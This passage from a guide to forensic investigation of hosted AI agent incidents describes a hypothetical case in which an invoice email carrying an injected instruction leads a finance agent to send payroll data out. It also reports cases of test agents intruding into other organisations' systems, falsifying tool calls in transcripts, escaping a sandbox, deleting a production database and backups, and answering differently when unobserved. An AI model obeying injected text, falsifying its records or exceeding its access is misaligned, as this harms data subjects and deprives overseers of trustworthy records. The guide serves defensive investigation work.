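Cai and colleagues consider adoption by providers the main barrier, since vendors must install suitable hardware, offer attestations and publish the hashes that customers need. Speed is now a lesser obstacle. When they ran a small model on an NVIDIA H100 processor with 64 simultaneous requests, turning on the processor's hardware protection reduced total output by less than 3%, although the first token took 16% longer to arrive.

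A hash chain needs no special hardware, so a customer can reasonably ask for one now. The vendor would add each new session event to the chain and send the latest hash to the customer's storage every hour. Until a vendor agrees, the customer can hash each export when it arrives and keep the hashes in a separate account. If the vendor later supplies a different version of the same session, the customer can prove that its copy has not changed since it arrived. The customer should compare the two versions event by event, because sessions grow and old content expires, and either would change the hash without tampering.

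## Investigating an incident with a hosted agent

The order of steps in an investigation matters because some records expire within days, and a hasty attempt to stop the agent can destroy others. It also helps to establish what happened from independent logs before reading the vendor's transcript, because the transcript may be incomplete or wrong.

### The procedure in order

These steps suit a customer whose agent runs on the vendor's servers but acts on systems that the vendor does not operate.

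1. Preserve the records. Export everything the vendor makes available about the agent, save a hash of each export and stop deletions in the customer's own logs. Ask the vendor in writing to stop its deletions too.
2. Suspend the agent's permissions. Disable its credentials in every connected system, but do not delete the agent, its account or its sessions, because the transcripts may disappear with them.
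3. Fix the time window. Start at the earliest event that might have contributed, such as a change to the agent's instructions, and end when the agent lost its access.
4. Build a timeline from the tool-side logs, with all times in UTC.
5. Add the vendor's transcript, matching each tool call to an entry in the timeline.
6. List what neither record explains, including entries that appear in only one of them.
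7. Ask the vendor for the missing material, by session, identifier and time. Ask for the records themselves as well as an explanation.
8. Report each finding with its evidence and a level of confidence.

If data is still leaving, one person should disable the credentials while another exports the logs. For example, after test agents had taken over an internal software store, OpenAI took the store offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials, all on 5 July 2026. Pausing the agent in the vendor's console may not be enough, since someone who has stolen its credentials can use them without the agent.

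A customer may need an AI model to read a long log, and should choose that model in advance. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company first tried to analyse the July 2026 intrusion into its systems with hosted models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to a model it could run on its own servers, which also kept the credentials in the log from leaving the company.

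Three levels of confidence are enough for the final report. A finding deserves high confidence if an independent record supports it and no plausible alternative remains. It deserves moderate confidence if it depends on a single source with a stake in the answer, such as the vendor, and low confidence if the investigator inferred it without a direct record.

### A payroll file leaves the company

In a hypothetical example, a company with 640 employees uses a hosted finance agent to process supplier invoices at 09:00 UTC every weekday. The agent has its own account, finance-agent, on the company's mail server, file store and accounting system, and all its tools act on these three systems. The company runs the software that connects the agent to these systems, and that software logs every request, including searches and reads, with the harness's tool-call identifier.

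At 15:30 on Thursday 12 November, the payroll manager finds the October payroll file among the agent's sent messages. By 15:50 the company has exported the logs and the transcript, asked the vendor to stop deletions and disabled the agent's credentials. The company decides to investigate the period from 27 October, when someone last changed the agent's instructions, to 15:50 on 12 November. The agent sent the message during Tuesday's session, so the company starts its detailed work with that session.

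The company's own logs produce this timeline:

| Time (UTC) | System | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November, 17:52:10 | Mail server | Email msg-31407, "Invoice 8830", arrives from outside |
| 10 November, 09:12:31 | Mail server | finance-agent opens msg-31407 |
| 09:13:05 | File store | finance-agent requests payroll-october.xlsx; the request times out |
| 09:13:07 | File store | finance-agent requests the same file and receives it |
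| 09:13:40 | Mail server | finance-agent sends the file to records@paydesk.example |
| 09:14:22 | Mail server | finance-agent forwards an email, "New starters: bank details", to the same address |

The company then counts the tool calls in the vendor's transcript of the session and compares them with its own logs:

| System | Calls in the vendor's transcript | Requests in the company's logs | Difference |
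|---|---|---|---|
| Mail server | 96 | 97 | 1 |
| File store | 58 | 59 | 1 |
| Accounting system | 58 | 58 | 0 |
| **Total** | **212** | **214** | **2** |

Totals alone can hide gaps, so the company also matches the entries by identifier. Every call in the transcript matches a request in the logs, but two logged requests remain unmatched.

One is the file-store request at 09:13:05, which timed out. It has the same identifier, call-8e31, as the request two seconds later. The vendor's software evidently retried the request automatically, so the transcript contains one tool call although the file store received two requests. The company can work this out without the vendor's help.

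The other is the forwarded email, whose identifier, call-c920, appears nowhere in the transcript, even in a fresh export. The request came from one of the vendor's network addresses, so it is unlikely that a thief used the credentials from elsewhere. But the harness may have failed to record a call by the agent, or something else on the vendor's side may have used the account. The company knows that the finance-agent account was used to send the email, but cannot yet say whether the agent sent it.

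This unexplained request is the more serious of the two because the forwarded email contained the bank details of 38 new employees. An investigator with only the transcript would not know that the email had been sent.

### What the company has to ask the vendor

The company's logs show what data left, when, and under which account. The transcript also contains the text of the invoice email, including an instruction to send payroll records and new starters' bank details to records@paydesk.example "for supplier verification". The agent requested the payroll file 34 seconds after opening that email and sent the file to that address. The company can therefore conclude with high confidence that the email prompted the transfer.

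It cannot tell why the agent obeyed. Perhaps a filter failed, or the model was always vulnerable to this wording, or the vendor had recently changed something. On Friday the company sends a request that names the records it needs:

```
Session ses-b204, 10 November 2026, 09:00:04 to 09:41:18 UTC

1. Every record of tool call call-c920, including the proxy's log.
2. The complete model input at the step that produced call-8e31.
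3. The result of any filter that examined email msg-31407.
4. The model, harness and system-prompt versions in use on each day
   from 27 October to 12 November, and what changed between them.
5. Any restart, error or gap in logging during the session.
6. All outgoing network traffic from the session's sandbox.
```

The contract determines whether the vendor has to answer. The company can't wait for a reply before it reports the breach, because the GDPR's 72-hour period ends on Sunday at 15:30. In its first notice to the regulator, the company reports what it has established on its own and says that the cause is still under investigation.

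The vendor replies the following Wednesday. Its proxy log contains call-c920 with the session's identifier. The harness restarted one second after the request went out, before writing the event to the session log. A filter had checked the invoice email and let it through. The model had not changed since early October, but on 6 November the vendor had updated the part of the harness that separates email text from the user's instructions.

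To find out whether that update mattered, the vendor restores the complete model input and runs the step 50 times with each version of the harness. The agent requests the payroll file in 31 of 50 runs with the new version and 3 of 50 with the old one. A gap that wide is very unlikely to be due to chance. The update made the agent much easier to trick, although the email could sometimes have succeeded without it.

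The company also has to examine the access it gave the agent, whose account could open payroll files even though it didn't need them to process invoices. Without that permission, the agent could not have moved the payroll file under either version of the harness.

The vendor can't supply the sandbox's network traffic because it does not record it. The company also repeats its comparison for every other session since 27 October and finds no suspicious messages. Its final report contains these findings:

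| Finding | Evidence | Who can establish it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The October payroll file, covering 640 people, left at 09:13:40 under the finance-agent account | Mail log, file-store log, transcript | The company | High |
| Bank details of 38 people left at 09:14:22 under the same account | Mail log | The company | High |
| The agent itself forwarded the bank details | The vendor's proxy log | The vendor | Moderate; the only source has a stake in the answer |
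| The invoice email prompted the transfer | Its wording, the timing and the matching address | The company | High |
| The harness update made the agent more likely to obey | 31 of 50 runs against three of 50 | The vendor | Moderate; the vendor ran the test |
| No other file left through the three connected systems | Their logs from 27 October to 12 November | The company | High for those systems; nobody recorded the sandbox's own traffic |

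An independent examiner could repeat the 50 runs to give more confidence in the measured effect of the update. The company might want to pay for this if it plans to claim its losses from the vendor.

### Hugging Face's logs and OpenAI's transcripts

The fullest public investigations of AI agents concern laboratory tests, not customers' deployments. OpenAI and Anthropic were each measuring their own models' hacking ability, with some safeguards turned off, when agents entered other organisations' systems. Those organisations had not deployed the agents, but the evidence was divided much as it was for the payroll company. The organisations held the logs of the systems the agents had acted on, while the AI company held the transcripts.

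Hugging Face detected the July 2026 intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its test agents.

On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its response to the attack. Its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. These shared details linked the two cases, much as tool-call identifiers link a transcript to a mail log. Until then, Hugging Face could describe the attack but could not identify whose agents had carried it out.

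Hugging Face later published a detailed timeline, whose summary appears in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The company reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. It concluded that the agents had accessed no customer content except five datasets and had read no customer records except operational data about search queries.

Hugging Face was lucky to have so much detail about the intrusion. While stopping it, the company had recovered some of the agents' own logs from a third company's server, and it matched them to its platform logs. Most organisations in its position would have only their platform logs.

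Even with the recovered logs, Hugging Face had to infer the agents' motive, and it believed they wanted to steal the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning traces, concluded that the agents seemed more interested in learning how the test was scored. Both explanations fit the intrusion, and only OpenAI's records could help choose between them.

### What OpenAI gave the outside investigators

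Wijk and colleagues had far more access than a customer could normally expect. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning, 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents used, and free use of a model to analyse it all. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

OpenAI still decided what the investigators saw. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems. They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers. The agreement limited them to seven questions about the agents' behaviour and excluded the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. One reader, commenting on the LessWrong copy of the report by Wijk and colleagues, called these terms extremely restrictive and asked for the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the US agency that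 investigates transport accidents.

The choice of transcripts affected the investigators' findings. At first they had two days and about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually added a larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. Each return visit led them to expand and revise their report significantly. A customer that receives only some sessions from a vendor should therefore ask how the vendor searched for them.

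To test whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's work, partly because containers had restarted, so the dataset held only a little over 90% of that activity. The payroll company's missing tool call is the same problem on a smaller scale.

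The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them. More seriously, agents had falsified tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, which showed one command while the system ran another. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

The risk of falsified tool calls is a strong reason to build the timeline from tool-side logs first. If an agent had disguised the email to records@paydesk.example as a harmless search, the transcript might still have shown the right number of calls.

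The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents to read most of it. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. A customer that uses a vendor's model to analyse that vendor's transcripts should check the important passages by hand, and preferably repeat the analysis with another company's model.

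### How Anthropic's findings changed

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own tests for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, reported that a review of 141,006 runs had found three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July. By the time of the report, it had reached two of the three, and neither had detected the activity.

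While collecting transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic discovered that its search had missed a set of tests that also had internet access. The missed tests included a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million of them more closely and found no other case as serious. By September it had told all the affected organisations.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it attributed the incidents mainly to a badly configured test and said its Claude models had believed the real systems were part of a simulation. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' stated reasoning.

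The new explanation came largely from rerun tests like the one described earlier for checking an agent's stated reason. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic made it clearer in the reruns that they were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task.

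In the original incident, an internal research model stopped its attack once it realised that the target was real, but on most of the reruns it carried on. A single transcript may therefore not reflect how an agent usually behaves.

The affected organisations could not have done any of this themselves, because the method requires the transcript and the model. Outsiders have received some of the evidence. Anthropic published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident and signed an agreement that gives METR at least eight weeks for its investigation. METR can also see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. These terms are broader than OpenAI's, but it is not yet clear how well they will work in practice.

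In October, EconoTimes' *AI Agents Read Confidential Records at Indian Firms During Testing* (2026) reported another group of cases that the model providers disclosed and the affected companies had not noticed. An organisation that waits for its own alerts may therefore never start an investigation.

### Incidents outside the laboratories

No ordinary customer appears to have published a full comparison of its own logs with a hosted agent's transcript, but some incidents from 2025 and 2026 show parts of the procedure in use.

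In August 2025, attackers used stolen credentials belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent sold by Salesloft, to take data from Salesforce. The attack affected more than 700 organisations, according to SC Media. One was the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, which used Drift on its website. Cloudflare had to find out what data the attackers had taken, but nobody needed to explain the agent's decisions because it had not malfunctioned.

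Cloudflare learned of the attack from Salesforce and Salesloft on 23 August, six days after the attackers finished. Salesloft had cut Drift's connections and posted a notice on 20 August without telling Cloudflare. Cloudflare then reconstructed the attackers' sign-ins and queries, timing many of them to the second. It confirmed that they had copied the text of support cases but not the attachments (Cloudflare, 2025).

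The attackers tried to hide the theft by deleting the record of their bulk export 24 seconds after it finished, and Cloudflare had to reconstruct it from the remaining logs. An investigator who looked only at the list of export jobs could have concluded that no export had taken place.

*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) describes how a coding agent took about nine seconds to wipe the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. The company's founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent deleted both the database and its backups with a single request to Railway, the infrastructure provider. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) adds that the agent had found a long-lived access token on a developer's machine. PocketOS later got its data back.

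Crane also had a written "confession" from the agent listing the safety rules it had broken. The request to Railway is good evidence of what the agent did, but the confession is much weaker evidence of why, because the agent wrote it afterwards in reply to a question. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers to researchers' questions about its incident. The model admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see the answer. An investigator can keep such a statement, but should label it as a later explanation and leave it out of the timeline.

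Sometimes the tool-side log reveals an agent's activity without identifying the agent. On 30 October 2026 WorkOS, a company that sells sign-in tools to software developers, noticed unusually many queries to its customer database. It traced them to an internal sales tool and removed public access to the tool, according to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026). The first confirmed access had occurred five days earlier. WorkOS attributed the queries to an AI agent only after a security researcher came forward to say the agent had escaped from a test.

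### Wording findings when records are missing

If the payroll company had relied on the vendor's transcript, it would have reported that one file had leaked and that no bank details were involved. It would have warned 640 people that their salaries had been exposed, but 38 of them would not have known that a stranger also had their account numbers. The transcript did not mention the second email, and the company would have wrongly treated that omission as evidence that no such email was sent.

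Careful wording helps prevent that mistake. In its first statement, Hugging Face said it had found "no evidence of tampering" with its public models and datasets, but that its software supply chain "was verified clean". The second phrase reports the result of a check. The first may also do so, or it may mean only that nobody came across signs of tampering, so readers need to know where the investigators looked.

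A finding about something that did not happen should therefore name the log, the period it covers and whether it would have recorded the event. These examples come from the payroll case:

| What the company has | Wording that goes too far | Wording that the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| A transcript with one outgoing file | "The agent sent one file." | "The transcript contains one outgoing file. We have not yet compared it with the mail log." |
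| Three logs with no other transfer | "No other data left." | "The mail, file and accounting logs from 27 October to 12 November contain no other suspicious transfer. They do not cover traffic from the vendor's sandbox." |
| A mail-log entry with no matching tool call | "The agent forwarded the bank details." | "The finance-agent account forwarded the bank details. The transcript has no matching call." |
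| A reasoning summary that calls the supplier genuine | "The agent believed the supplier was genuine." | "According to the summary of its reasoning, the agent treated the supplier as genuine." |

How much an empty log proves depends on how reliably it records the event in question. Let *p* be the chance, before anyone checks the log, that the event happened, and let *c* be the share of such events that the log records. If the log contains no entry, then:

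chance that it happened anyway = *p*(1 − *c*) ÷ (*p*(1 − *c*) + 1 − *p*)

Suppose the investigators initially put the chance that another file left at 50%. An empty log lowers that chance to about 1% if the log records 99% of such transfers, but only to about 29% if it records 60%. Nobody recorded the sandbox's traffic, so *c* is zero there and the chance stays at 50%. The customer can estimate *c* with the test actions described in the previous section.

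The formula assumes that an entry's contents do not affect whether the log loses it. That assumption fails when an intruder deletes the evidence, as the Drift attackers did, or when an agent falsifies its own tool calls. The formula's result is then far too reassuring, and only a record that the intruder or agent could not tamper with will help.

When the records can't rule something out, the customer can act as if it happened. Cloudflare found 104 of its access tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all, although it had seen no suspicious use of them. The payroll company should similarly treat every file the agent opened in Tuesday's session as exposed, because the sandbox could have sent any of them outside without leaving a record.
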